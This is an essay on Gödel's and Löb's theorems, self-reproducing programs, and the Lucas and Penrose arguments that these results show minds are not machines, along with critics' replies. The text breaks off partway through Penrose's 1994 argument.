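# Self-reference arguments against machine minds and how they fared as predictions

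## Gödel's theorems, Löb's theorem and programs that describe themselves

Self-reference arguments against machine minds start from results in mathematical logic and conclude that a computer cannot understand, know or trust itself in some way that matters. They draw on two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and one that Martin Hugo Löb published in 1955. Gödel's first theorem shows that any consistent system of axioms that can handle a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither provable nor refutable. His second shows that no such system can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem shows that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. In 1951 Gödel concluded only that either no machine can match the mathematical output of an idealised human mind, or some mathematical truths are beyond even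 that mind's power to prove. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) traces arguments for the first alternative back to Ernest Nagel and James Newman in 1956.

The theorems are settled mathematics. The arguments against machine minds add premises about what minds can do or what a machine must be like, and most of the disagreement is over those premises. Separating the mathematics from the premises requires a fairly exact statement of the theorems, along with a less famous result from the same period that shows how much self-reference a machine is capable of.

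### Formal systems and listing programs

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting points, and rules of inference, which yield new statements from old ones. The system is formal because a computer could check whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A computer can therefore also check whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A theorem is a statement that has a proof.

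The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication. One axiom is that zero is not the next number after any number. Others specify how addition and multiplication work. The rest express mathematical induction, the principle that if zero has some property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

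Every formal system corresponds to a program that lists its theorems. The program works through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each is a proof, and prints the last line of every proof. Given unlimited time and memory, it prints every theorem and nothing else.

Conversely, any program that prints arithmetical sentences yields a formal system. The system needs axioms that a computer can recognise, and the logician William Craig showed how to get them by replacing the *n*th printed sentence with *n* copies of it joined by "and". A computer can then test a candidate axiom by counting the copies, running the program until it has printed that many sentences, and checking whether the last one matches the copied sentence. The resulting system proves the printed sentences and whatever follows from them by logic. Koellner calls the match between what formal systems prove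 and what Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited time and memory) produce a basic theorem of the field, and both sides of the later debate accept it. This match is why results about formal systems apply to a computer's output, but they apply only so far as someone treats that output as a list of asserted statements.

Listing the theorems of PA is weaker than deciding whether a given sentence is a theorem. The listing program will eventually print every theorem, but a sentence it has not yet printed may still appear later. For some collections, a computer can list every member but no computer can tell members from non-members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this fact as the abstract core of Gödel's first theorem. If PA proved or disproved every arithmetical sentence, a computer could decide whether any given sentence was a theorem by running the list until the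 sentence or its negation appeared. No such decision procedure exists, so PA can neither prove nor disprove some sentences.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, a contradiction lets it prove every sentence in its language. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can prove something false, and the second theorem gives an example.

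### The Gödel sentence

Gödel's own proof establishes that an unsettled sentence exists and shows how to write one down. Let *F* be PA or any consistent formal system that extends it.

The first step is to code sentences as numbers. Computers already store text as a string of zeros and ones, which can be read as one large number. Any code will do if a machine can translate in both directions. Write ⌜*A*⌝ for the code number of a sentence *A*. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they get code numbers as well. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation on numbers, which arithmetic can express with a formula Proof(*x*, *y*) that is true exactly when *x* codes a proof in *F* of the sentence with code *y*. For any two particular numbers, *F* proves this formula if it is true and its negation if it is false. Let Provable(*y*) abbreviate "there is a number *x* such that Proof(*x*, *y*)".

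The second step, the diagonal construction, produces a sentence that is linked to its own code number. It looks like a trick the first time. Consider formulas with one blank in them, such as "*x* is even". Filling the blank with a number is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express it too. Let sub(*m*, *n*) be the code number of what results when one takes the formula with code *m* and writes the number *n* in its blank. Nothing stops *n* from being *m* itself. Then, following in outline the construction in Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*:

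1. Choose any property *A* that the language can express.
2. Form the formula *B*(*x*): "sub(*x*, *x*) has property *A*".
3. This formula has a code number. Call it *k*.
4. Write *k* in the blank. The result is a sentence, *B*(*k*): "sub(*k*, *k*) has property *A*". Call it *D*.

The number sub(*k*, *k*) is the code of the sentence you get by writing *k* in the blank of formula number *k*, which is *B*(*x*). That sentence is *D*, so *D* is true exactly if ⌜*D*⌝ has property *A*, and *F* can prove this equivalence by calculating sub(*k*, *k*).

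For the last step, let *A* be the property of not being provable in *F*. The construction gives a sentence *G*, the Gödel sentence of *F*, for which *F* proves

*G* ↔ not Provable(⌜*G*⌝).

Suppose *F* proved *G*. The proof would have a code number, which *F* could check, and so *F* would prove Provable(⌜*G*⌝). By the equivalence, *F* would also prove not-*G*, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*. Since *G* is true exactly if *F* does not prove it, *G* is then true.

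*F* does not prove not-*G* either, but showing this requires an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. If a consistent *F* proved not-*G*, it would prove that some number codes a proof of *G*, while also proving for each particular number that it does not code one. Gödel had to assume that this does not happen. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency alone is enough.

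Popular accounts often gloss *G* as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about this reading, because the construction guarantees only that *G* and the statement that *G* is not provable have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. *G* is a statement about whole numbers and would be very long if written out in full.

*G* is also unprovable only relative to *F*. A system that adds *G* to *F* as an axiom proves *G* in one line, though it has a Gödel sentence of its own. The theorem does not apply to every mathematical theory. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication and the elementary theory of the real numbers are both complete, meaning that they prove or refute every sentence in their language.

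An outside observer who moves from "*F* does not prove *G*" to "*G* is true" relies on the premise that *F* is consistent, and *F* itself can prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". Any advantage the observer has must therefore lie in knowing that *F* is consistent, and no mechanical procedure can determine consistency in every case. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, proves this roughly as follows. Suppose some program could sort all listing programs into consistent and inconsistent ones. Then a second program could print the theorems of PA and the Gödel sentence of each consistent program. Everything it printed would be true, so its own list would be consistent and would have to include its own Gödel sentence, which is impossible because a consistent program cannot list its own Gödel sentence.

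### The second theorem and Löb's theorem

*F* is consistent if it does not prove an absurdity such as 0 = 1, and arithmetic can express this as the sentence "not Provable(⌜0 = 1⌝)", abbreviated Con(*F*). The argument that a consistent *F* does not prove *G* is elementary enough to formalize in *F*, so *F* proves "if Con(*F*), then *G*". If *F* also proved Con(*F*), it would prove *G*, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent *F*. So a consistent *F* does not prove Con(*F*), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

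Gödel's second theorem gives an example of a consistent system that proves a false statement. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, so adding the negation of Con(PA) as an axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged system then proves, falsely, that PA is inconsistent.

The second theorem still allows consistency proofs that use methods from outside the system. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in the 1930s, using a form of induction that goes beyond what PA can justify. The theorem also depends on how provability is expressed inside the system. Rosser's technique uses an artificial definition, on which a sentence counts as provable only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. For a consistent system, this definition picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one, but *F* can prove "consistency"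 when it is defined this way. Most logicians regard this as a curiosity, because the artificial definition assumes part of what was to be proved. A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

Consistency is a weak requirement to place on one's own reasoning. Soundness is stronger and requires that everything *F* proves be true. *F* cannot express its own soundness in one sentence, because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for arithmetic (a related theorem usually credited to Alfred Tarski). It can express soundness only case by case, with a separate sentence "if *F* proves *P*, then *P*" for each *P*. Which of these sentences can *F* prove?

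The answer came out of a puzzle. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the mirror image of the Gödel sentence, a sentence equivalent to its own provability: is it provable or not? Löb answered three years later that it is, and his paper contained a more general result, which Löb credited to an anonymous referee. The referee was Henkin. The general result is what logicians now call Löb's theorem:

*If F proves "if F proves P, then P", then F already proves P.*

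So *F* can prove "if *F* proves this statement, then it is true" only in the trivial cases, where *F* can prove the statement itself. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems to take no insight into prime numbers to show that *if* PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture holds, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove this conditional only if it can prove the conjecture outright.

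The proof is brief, and the version here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Write □*A* for Provable(⌜*A*⌝). It uses three facts about provability in *F*:

- (a) if *F* proves *A*, then *F* proves □*A*;
- (b) *F* proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*);
- (c) *F* proves □*A* → □□*A*.

Fact (a) holds because *F* can check proofs, (b) because anyone with proofs of *A* → *B* and of *A* can join them into a proof of *B*, and (c) because *F* can carry out the reasoning behind (a). Now assume that *F* proves □*P* → *P*. The diagonal construction supplies a sentence *L* for which *F* proves *L* ↔ (□*L* → *P*). Then *F* proves each of these in turn:

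1. □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*), from the equivalence by (a) and (b);
2. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*), from line 1 by (b);
3. □*L* → □*P*, from line 2 and (c);
4. □*L* → *P*, from line 3 and the assumption;
5. *L*, because line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence;
6. □*L*, from line 5 by (a);
7. *P*, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let *P* be the contradiction 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the sentence "if *F* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "*F* does not prove 0 = 1", which is Con(*F*). So if *F* proved Con(*F*), then by Löb's theorem *F* would prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

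### Programs that contain their own text

From all this one might guess that self-reference is something machines are bad at. There is even an intuitive argument for it: a complete description of a machine, stored inside the machine, would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The argument is wrong, and a two-line program in the language Python refutes it:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
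print(s % s)
```

When run, the program prints exactly those two lines. The first line stores a template with a slot marked %r. The second line fills the slot with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (The code \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.) The regress never starts because the program uses the template twice, once as an instruction and once as the material that the instruction works on. The same method works in English: *Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Someone who follows this instruction reproduces the whole text.

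Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Under the rules in the teaching notes *Quine Programs*, a quine may not open the file in which it is stored, so it has to compute its text. Quines exist in every general-purpose programming language, and *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) mentions one in C that is 80 characters long. The template that fills its own slot repeats the diagonal construction, with a string in place of the number *k*.

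A program can do more than print its own text. In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved that it can do anything with its text that any other program could do with it. His recursion theorem states that for every program *A* that takes two inputs, there is a program *R* that, on any input *w*, behaves exactly as *A* does on the pair (text of *R*, *w*). A programmer can therefore write "get the full text of this program" as a line in any program, and the theorem guarantees that a working version exists. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) reports that Kleene gave the result two lines at the end of a section in a short note, and discusses eighteen of its applications.

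Fenner's proof uses a helper program, *T*. Given the text of any program *M*, *T* writes the text of a new program: "On input *w*, first run *M* on *M*'s own text and call the result *r*. Then run *A* on (*r*, *w*)." When *T* is given its own text, it writes the text of a program *R*: "On input *w*, first run *T* on *T*'s own text and call the result *r*. Then run *A* on (*r*, *w*)." Running *T* on its own text produces the text of *R*, so *r* is the text of *R*, as the theorem requires. The procedure is mechanical, so one program can convert any *A* into the matching *R*.

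Fenner takes the theorem to refute an early objection to AI, that humans are self-aware and machines are not. This is fair if self-awareness means having access to one's own program, and by that measure machines do better than people, who cannot inspect their own wiring. The theorem does not address whether machines have experiences.

The recursion theorem also gives a short proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let *R* be a program that searches through all proofs in *F* and halts if it finds a proof of the statement "*R* never halts". If *F* proves the statement, *R* finds the proof and halts, so *F* has proved something false. A sound *F* therefore cannot prove the statement, so *R* searches forever and the statement is true. This unprovable truth is about what a program does, and it depends on the program having access to its own text.

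### Self-description, self-prediction and self-certification

Arguments from Gödel tend to switch between several meanings of "knowing oneself". Self-description is having a correct account of one's own program or behaviour. Self-prediction is saying in advance what one will do. Self-certification is proving that one's own reasoning is consistent or sound. The theorems have very different consequences for these three abilities, as the program that lists the theorems of PA can illustrate.

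By the recursion theorem, a programmer can alter the lister so that it begins by printing its own complete text. Nothing in Gödel's or Löb's work rules out this exact self-description.

The programmer can also make the lister forecast its own output. Before printing anything, the program finds the tenth theorem. It then prints "the tenth theorem on this list will be such and such", followed by the list, and the forecast is always right. Self-prediction is not always this easy. A program that tried to forecast its behaviour by first running a full copy of itself would never finish, since the copy would also begin by running a copy. Nor can any forecaster be right about every program, because a program can run a given forecaster on its own text and then do the opposite of the forecast. Informal versions of the argument rely heavily on this limit, but it only rules out a universal forecaster,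 and plenty of programs still predict themselves correctly.

If PA is consistent, the lister can never print Con(PA). It can print "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", because it can print "2 + 2 = 4", but it cannot print "if PA proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The same limit applies to every consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, however powerful, and to every program that lists the theorems of such a system.

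The bar also applies only to proofs within the system itself. People can still have other good grounds for trusting the system, such as a long record without a contradiction or a proof in some other system. The programmer can also add Con(PA) to the axioms, and the new lister then prints "PA is consistent" straight away. It does not print that the new, larger system is consistent, and adding that sentence as a further axiom produces another system with the same gap.

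## Lucas: every machine has a truth it cannot assert

In their popular 1958 book on Gödel's proof, Nagel and Newman argued cautiously against machine minds. They wrote that the brain seems to follow rules far more powerful than those of "currently conceived artificial machines", which left room for better machines later. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) recounts the dispute that followed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called the argument a plain misapplication of Gödel's theorem. In *Putnam's Review of Gödel's Proof*, Nagel and Newman answered that he had simply assumed a machine could construct any consistency proof a person could, an assumption that much of the later debate returns to.

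John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, read a much bolder version to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959. In the published paper, Lucas (1961), *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, he argued that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism, the thesis that a computer program could reproduce the human mind, or at least its mathematical output. The argument has four premises:

1. A machine is a concrete formal system. It has a fixed stock of starting assumptions and kinds of operation, which one can write down as axioms and rules of inference. Each run of the machine then corresponds to a proof.
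2. A machine that models the mind must produce truths of arithmetic, because people do. Its formal system, if consistent, therefore has a Gödel sentence.
3. The machine cannot produce this sentence as true, because its system does not prove it.
4. We can see that the sentence is true, by following Gödel's reasoning from outside the system.

Lucas concluded that a mind can do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind. He argued that the same reasoning applies to any machine, so no machine can be an adequate model. He claimed only that minds and machines differ in this respect, and allowed that machines might do better than people at nearly everything else.

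Alan Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person who outwits one machine in this way has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas replied that it is enough to defeat each machine with a sentence of its own, because a mechanist has to hold that some single machine can do everything a mind can. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and Lucas responds with that machine's Gödel sentence. If the mechanist then names an improved machine, Lucas responds with a new sentence.

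Lucas thought such a result was almost to be expected, because a machine's Gödel sentence is in effect a question about the machine's own processes. He held that people can reflect on their own performance without needing an extra part. He allowed that a machine might "consider" its performance in a loose sense, but argued that it would need an extra part to use what it found, which would make it a different machine.

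A machine can take itself into account without becoming a different machine, contrary to Lucas's claim. Adding a system's Gödel sentence as an axiom does produce a new system, but by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own full text and use it in any computation, with nothing added afterwards. For example, a programmer could write a program that lists everything that follows from Peano arithmetic together with the axiom "the list printed by this program is consistent". However, that list is inconsistent, because by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. The machine lacks a trustworthy way to establish its own consistency, and Lucas needs some reason to think that people have one.

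### Machines that change their axioms

Krajewski considers the first premise the least controversial. Neural networks, parallel processing and machine learning have not expanded what an idealised computer can compute, and Lucas allowed for machines that choose at random among valid steps. Some critics objected that "producing a sentence as true" mixes a word for machines with a word for people. Krajewski avoids this problem by imagining a green light that comes on with some of the machine's outputs. Gödel's theorem applies to the list of green-lit sentences if the list is consistent, whatever the sentences mean to the machine.

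Lucas is right that adding a machine's Gödel sentence to its axioms only produces a new machine with another Gödel sentence it cannot prove. The same holds for a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences without end, because a finite rule still generates all these axioms and Gödel's theorem therefore applies to the result.

The process can continue past an infinite series of additions. Tracking the stages then requires transfinite ordinals, which are numbers for counting beyond the infinite. No program can name all the ordinals needed, and Douglas Hofstadter inferred that a human player would also run out of names at some point. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the text of a 1990 talk, replied that Hofstadter had assumed that minds share the limits of machines, which was the question at issue. He added that the mechanist needs the new names, while the mind only has to go one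 step beyond whatever machine the mechanist proposes. That seems right as an account of the game, but the extra step yields a truth only if the proposed machine is consistent. Krajewski cites the philosopher Stewart Shapiro's view that the transfinite process helps neither side.

The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that works by trial and error, adopting unproved statements such as Goldbach's conjecture as provisional axioms and dropping any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that such a machine might adopt the negation of its own Gödel sentence. The negation is false but leads to no contradiction, so the machine would never drop it. If the machine instead had careful rules for choosing axioms, Lucas argued, one could apply Gödel's method to those rules.

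This last step is hasty. A computer can list every statement that Rogers's machine adopts, but the list includes statements the machine later withdraws, so it may well be inconsistent. The statements the machine never withdraws may be consistent, but there may be no program that lists them, because the machine may never be able to mark a statement as final. Putnam made the general point in 1995, in a remark Krajewski quotes, that programs that revise their conclusions, as mathematicians do, "are not of the kind to which Gödel's Theorem applies".

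Suppose a machine provisionally accepts every statement of the form "no number has property *A*", where a computer can check whether any given number has the property. The machine keeps testing numbers and drops a statement when it finds a counterexample. In the long run it keeps all the true statements of this form and drops all the false ones. Gödel sentences can be put in this form, so the machine ends up holding the Gödel sentence of every consistent system, though its testing never establishes that no counterexample will turn up. Lucas could say that this is guessing rather than seeing the truth, but then he would need to explain how human seeing differs from well-supported guessing.

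### Seeing that the sentence is true

Putnam objects mainly to the fourth premise. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much too. Lucas therefore has to know that the system is consistent.

Putnam argued that the mistake is to move from "I can see that, if the system is consistent, the sentence is true" to "if the system is consistent, I can see that the sentence is true", which does not follow. For example, I can see that if a sealed envelope contains the winning ticket, it is worth a million pounds. It does not follow that, if the ticket is inside, I can see that the envelope is worth a million pounds.

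Most people accept that a simple system such as PA is consistent, but it would be harder to establish this for a program that matched a human mind. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, points out that such a program would be incomprehensibly intricate, and that years of sensible behaviour would not prove it consistent, just as sharing an office with someone for fifteen years does not prove that they will never go mad. Even short systems can be hard to judge. The consistency of New Foundations, a set theory that W. V. Quine devised, was an open question when Lucas and Putnam were arguing and remained one for decades, and understanding Gödel's proof did not help settle it.

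Lucas first answered, in 1961, that Gödel's second theorem forbids only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, so people can still argue informally for their own consistency. He argued that people withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it, do not assert just anything, and must assume they are consistent in order to think at all. These are decent reasons for trusting one's own reasoning, but they do not establish that a particular enormous program is free of contradictions. A machine could also follow a policy of withdrawing contradictions, and an observer could have the same sort of reasons for trusting it.

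His later answer, in *Satan stultified* (Lucas 2003, a reprint of a 1968 paper), is that the mechanist supplies the premise of consistency in the game. Anyone who claims that Lucas is machine *M* must hold that *M* is consistent, since an inconsistent machine could not be a model of him. If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether *M* can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the answer is yes, *M* is inconsistent. If it is no, *M* must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and so the Gödel sentence is true. Lucas added that not even Satan could give an answer that saved the mechanist's claim.

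Krajewski objects that requiring mechanists to propose only consistent machines credits them with a power that no machine has, because no program can tell in every case whether a machine is consistent. Lucas's reply, from 1990, is that mechanists need to vouch only for the consistency of the machine they propose, and that one who cannot do so has not done the necessary work. I think this is a fair rule for a debate, but it does not settle whether mechanism is true. A person might be equivalent to a consistent machine even if nobody can vouch for its consistency, a possibility that Paul Benacerraf developed in 1967.

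David Lewis, a philosopher then at Princeton, found another problem with taking the premise from the mechanist. If an accusation allows Lucas to assert something new, it may allow a machine to do so too. Lewis (1979), in *Lucas Against Mechanism II*, therefore separates what *M* asserts when nobody has accused it of anything from what it asserts on being told "you are *M*". Suppose that Lucas really is *M*, hears the accusation, and responds with a sentence stating that *M*'s output is consistent. There are two things this sentence could mean:

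- It could be about *M*'s output before the accusation. Then it is true, assuming that Lucas's ordinary arithmetic is true. But *M* can assert it after the accusation without any contradiction, so Lucas has done nothing that *M* cannot do.
- It could be about *M*'s output after the accusation. That output includes the sentence itself, so *M* is now asserting its own consistency, and by the second theorem its output is inconsistent. The sentence is then false. Lucas cannot argue that it is true without assuming that everything he now asserts is true, this sentence included.

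Either way, Lucas could be *M*. I think this is the most damaging reply to the game version because it works within the rules Lucas insisted on.

A mechanist can also deny that people are consistent. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that we are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that people correct them. He also considered a machine with an extra rule that suppresses contradictions, for example by rejecting whichever of two conflicting results has the longer proof. He thought this irrational because the machine would accept a form of argument at one time and reject it at another only for convenience.

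These replies do not deal with a hidden contradiction that nobody has run into. Krajewski mentions Gottlob Frege, whose carefully built system of logic turned out to be inconsistent, and notes that mathematicians carried on much as before when paradoxes appeared in set theory. He still agrees with Lucas that it is hard to believe in a hopelessly inconsistent mind. By 1990 Lucas accepted that the Gödelian argument "can avail us nothing" against a hidden inconsistency. He argued instead that mechanists who appeal to one undermine all rational argument, including the case for mechanism. That may be a good point, but it does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

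### Truths that Lucas cannot assert

Lucas's conclusion also depends on people not having the kind of limit he found in machines. Whiteley (1962), in a reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*, described the argument as "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it consistently, it is false. If he doesn't assert it in order to remain consistent, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can assert it.

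Hofstadter later argued along the same lines, while J. Martin and K. Engleman defended Lucas, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. The parallel is loose because a Gödel sentence is a precise statement about whole numbers, whereas "consistently assert" is an undefined phrase in ordinary English. But the example shows that an onlooker may be able to state a truth about someone that the person cannot, and that this does not show whether either of them is a machine.

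In *Lucas against Mechanism*, first published in 1969, Lewis (2003) asks how much arithmetic Lucas can vouch for. He credits Lucas with a sound rule for inferring, from the set of sentences that some machine would print, the sentence stating that this set is consistent. If the printed sentences are all true, so is the inferred one. Lewis uses the name "Lucas arithmetic" for everything that follows from the axioms of PA by ordinary logic and this rule. No machine can list exactly the sentences of Lucas arithmetic. If one did, the list would include the sentence stating its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem the list would then be inconsistent, which is impossible because all its sentences are true.

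So if Lucas could produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine. But he would need to recognise its theorems, and some of their proofs are infinitely long because the rule can take infinitely many premises. Even the finite proofs cannot all be checked mechanically, because checking a use of the rule requires deciding whether a given set of sentences is the complete output of a given machine. A general method for doing that would also decide whether any given program halts, which no program can do. Lewis concluded that Lucas can go some way beyond PA and still be a machine.

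In a 1970 rejoinder to *Lucas against Mechanism*, Lucas (2003) answered that he does not need all of Lucas arithmetic, only one theorem per machine, as long as the mechanist has to name the machine first. This leaves him less to verify, but he must still know that the sentences each machine prints are consistent, which brings back Putnam's objection.

### Why a general method of winning fails

Constructing a Gödel sentence is itself mechanical, so a machine could play Lucas's side of the game. In *Human and Machine Logic*, Lucas (2003) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good as saying that a second computer "could put the human operator out of a job". When Benacerraf made a similar point, Lucas replied that the second computer is not the machine he is said to be. That is true, but it leaves open what happens when somebody claims that Lucas is the second computer. Krajewski proves a theorem that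 covers this case.

Number all the possible machines, and call a machine consistent if the arithmetical sentences it asserts are consistent. A method for beating the mechanist takes the number *n* of a machine and returns a sentence *F*(*n*). Krajewski makes three assumptions:

- a computer could carry out the method;
- the method gives an answer for at least every consistent machine;
- when machine *n* is consistent, *F*(*n*) is a sentence that machine *n* does not assert.

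The answers need not be Gödel sentences or even true. These assumptions imply that the set of all the method's answers is inconsistent.

To prove this, suppose the set of answers is consistent. A computer could list the answers, so some machine, say number *k*, asserts exactly those sentences. Machine *k* is then consistent, so the method gives an answer *F*(*k*) that machine *k* does not assert. But *F*(*k*) is one of the method's answers, and machine *k* asserts all of them. This is a contradiction, so the set of answers is inconsistent.

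A player might make the weaker promise to respond only to sound machines, those that assert nothing false. The same proof, with "sound" in place of "consistent", shows that at least one of the player's answers is false. Krajewski credits Hao Wang and G. Lee Bowie with earlier versions of the result for the case where the answers are Gödel sentences.

Lucas could avoid the theorem by denying that a computer could carry out his method. In 1990 he distinguished the exact procedure, which he agreed a machine could follow, from "a certain style of arguing" that a mind can grasp and adapt but nobody can specify completely. Krajewski responds that this assumes the mind has powers beyond any computer's, which is what the argument was meant to prove. Lucas could also answer only the few machines that mechanists actually name. The theorem would then not apply, but he would still have to avoid inconsistent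 machines, because the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent machine is false and basic arithmetic can refute it. The theorem does not show that minds are machines, and Krajewski does not claim that it does.

Krajewski reports that most mathematical logicians now think Lucas's argument fails, and Rucker calls it "a thoroughly dead horse". Lucas took some encouragement from his critics' disagreement about where it goes wrong. Some say that we may be consistent machines that cannot establish their own consistency, and others that we may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski points out that if we are machines, one of these must be true, and the argument fails either way. Gödel's theorem does show that if a person's mathematical output is the same as that of some consistent machine, the person cannot prove the sentence expressing that machine's consistency.

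## Penrose: mathematical understanding is not computation

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reworked it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas wanted to show that minds are not mechanisms of any kind, whereas Penrose accepts that the brain produces the mind by physical means and concludes that some process in the brain is one no computer can simulate. Known physics includes no such process, so he calls for new physics.

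Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, recalls hearing Gödel's theorem explained in a Cambridge logic course in 1952 or 1953. Before then, his views had been close to what people now call strong AI, and he had worried that the theorem put some mathematical truths beyond human reason. He concluded from the course that human reason can go beyond any fixed set of rules, as long as it can trust those rules. Most of the dispute about his argument concerns that condition.

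### Procedures that nobody can know to be sound

Penrose works with P-sentences, which state that a particular computation never halts. The statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent is an example, since it amounts to saying that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will never halt.

Suppose mathematicians establish P-sentences by following some sound procedure *A*, meaning that, given the number *q* of a program and an input *n*, *A* halts only if program *q* never halts on *n*. When *A* is given the same number twice, its behaviour depends on one number, so it matches some program on the numbered list, say program *k*. Running program *k* on input *k* is therefore the same as running *A* on the pair (*k*, *k*). If that run halted, the soundness of *A* would imply that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So program *k* never halts on input *k*. Anyone who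 knows that *A* is sound can follow this reasoning and learn this P-sentence, which *A* cannot establish.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find mathematical truth by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion, and Penrose notes that none of his nine critics disputes it. But mathematicians might use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Gödel could not rule out a "theorem-proving machine" that people might discover through experience and that in fact produces exactly the mathematical truths they can perceive, although they could never prove it reliable. Penrose grants that such a machine is logically possible but argues that it is too implausible to take seriously.

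The logician Solomon Feferman found many technical mistakes in the 1994 book. For example, Penrose wrote that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to its axioms always leaves it consistent. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) gives as a counterexample the consistent system, described earlier, that adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Adding that system's Gödel sentence produces a contradiction. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that they do not by themselves defeat Penrose's argument. Feferman also thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion.

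### Evolved and learned algorithms

Penrose has three arguments against the idea that mathematicians reason by an unknowable algorithm. The first is that they do not rely on rules they find dubious. If *F* is the system behind their reasoning, they can see that each axiom is true and each rule valid, and therefore that *F* is sound. Chalmers answers that *F* could be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network that eventually gives a verdict on a statement it is given. Craig's method will turn such a program into axioms and rules, but they may be as complicated as the program itself. People can find each small step of their reasoning obvious even when the process that makes it seem obvious is too complex for anyone to check.

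Penrose's second argument is about evolution. He points out that human mathematicians can go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, for example by accepting the Gödel sentence of those axioms. This ability was of no use to our remote ancestors, so he argues that natural selection could hardly have produced an algorithm that has it. Selection could have favoured a general ability to understand, which later turned out to work for mathematics as well. This is a reasonable account of where mathematical ability came from, but a mechanist can accept all of it. It counts against mechanism only if a general ability to understand cannot be computational, which is the point in dispute.

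The third argument deals with machines that learn. Penrose allows that neural networks, genetic algorithms, random inputs and simulated environments might yield a robot mathematician of "almost unimaginable complication". But its builders know which procedures they used and can tell the robot. One could in principle use those procedures to construct a formal system that proves whatever the robot would firmly assert. In the book's imaginary dialogue, a robot learns how its makers built it, works through the consequences and goes mad.

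This argument gives the robot an accurate description of itself, which no theorem forbids. By simulating its training procedure, the robot could learn what it will assert, but not whether those assertions are true. Chalmers adds that facts learned from outside, such as the results of a brain scan or design documents, go beyond the resources of the original system. *F* could learn from such a source that *F* is consistent, and this would not contradict Gödel's theorem. To complete the argument, Penrose needs the robot to have some other reason to trust everything it firmly asserts.

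### The new argument of 1994

Penrose's new argument finds that ground in a mathematician's trust in mathematical proof, so nobody has to examine *F* and judge it sound. In the lines below, "I am *F*" is short for "*F* captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans".

1. Suppose that I am *F*.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so *F* is sound.
3. Let *F′* be *F* with the extra axiom "I am *F*". On the supposition, this axiom is true, so *F′* is sound too.
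4. Therefore the Gödel sentence of *F′*, written *G*(*F′*), is true, and *F′* does not prove it.
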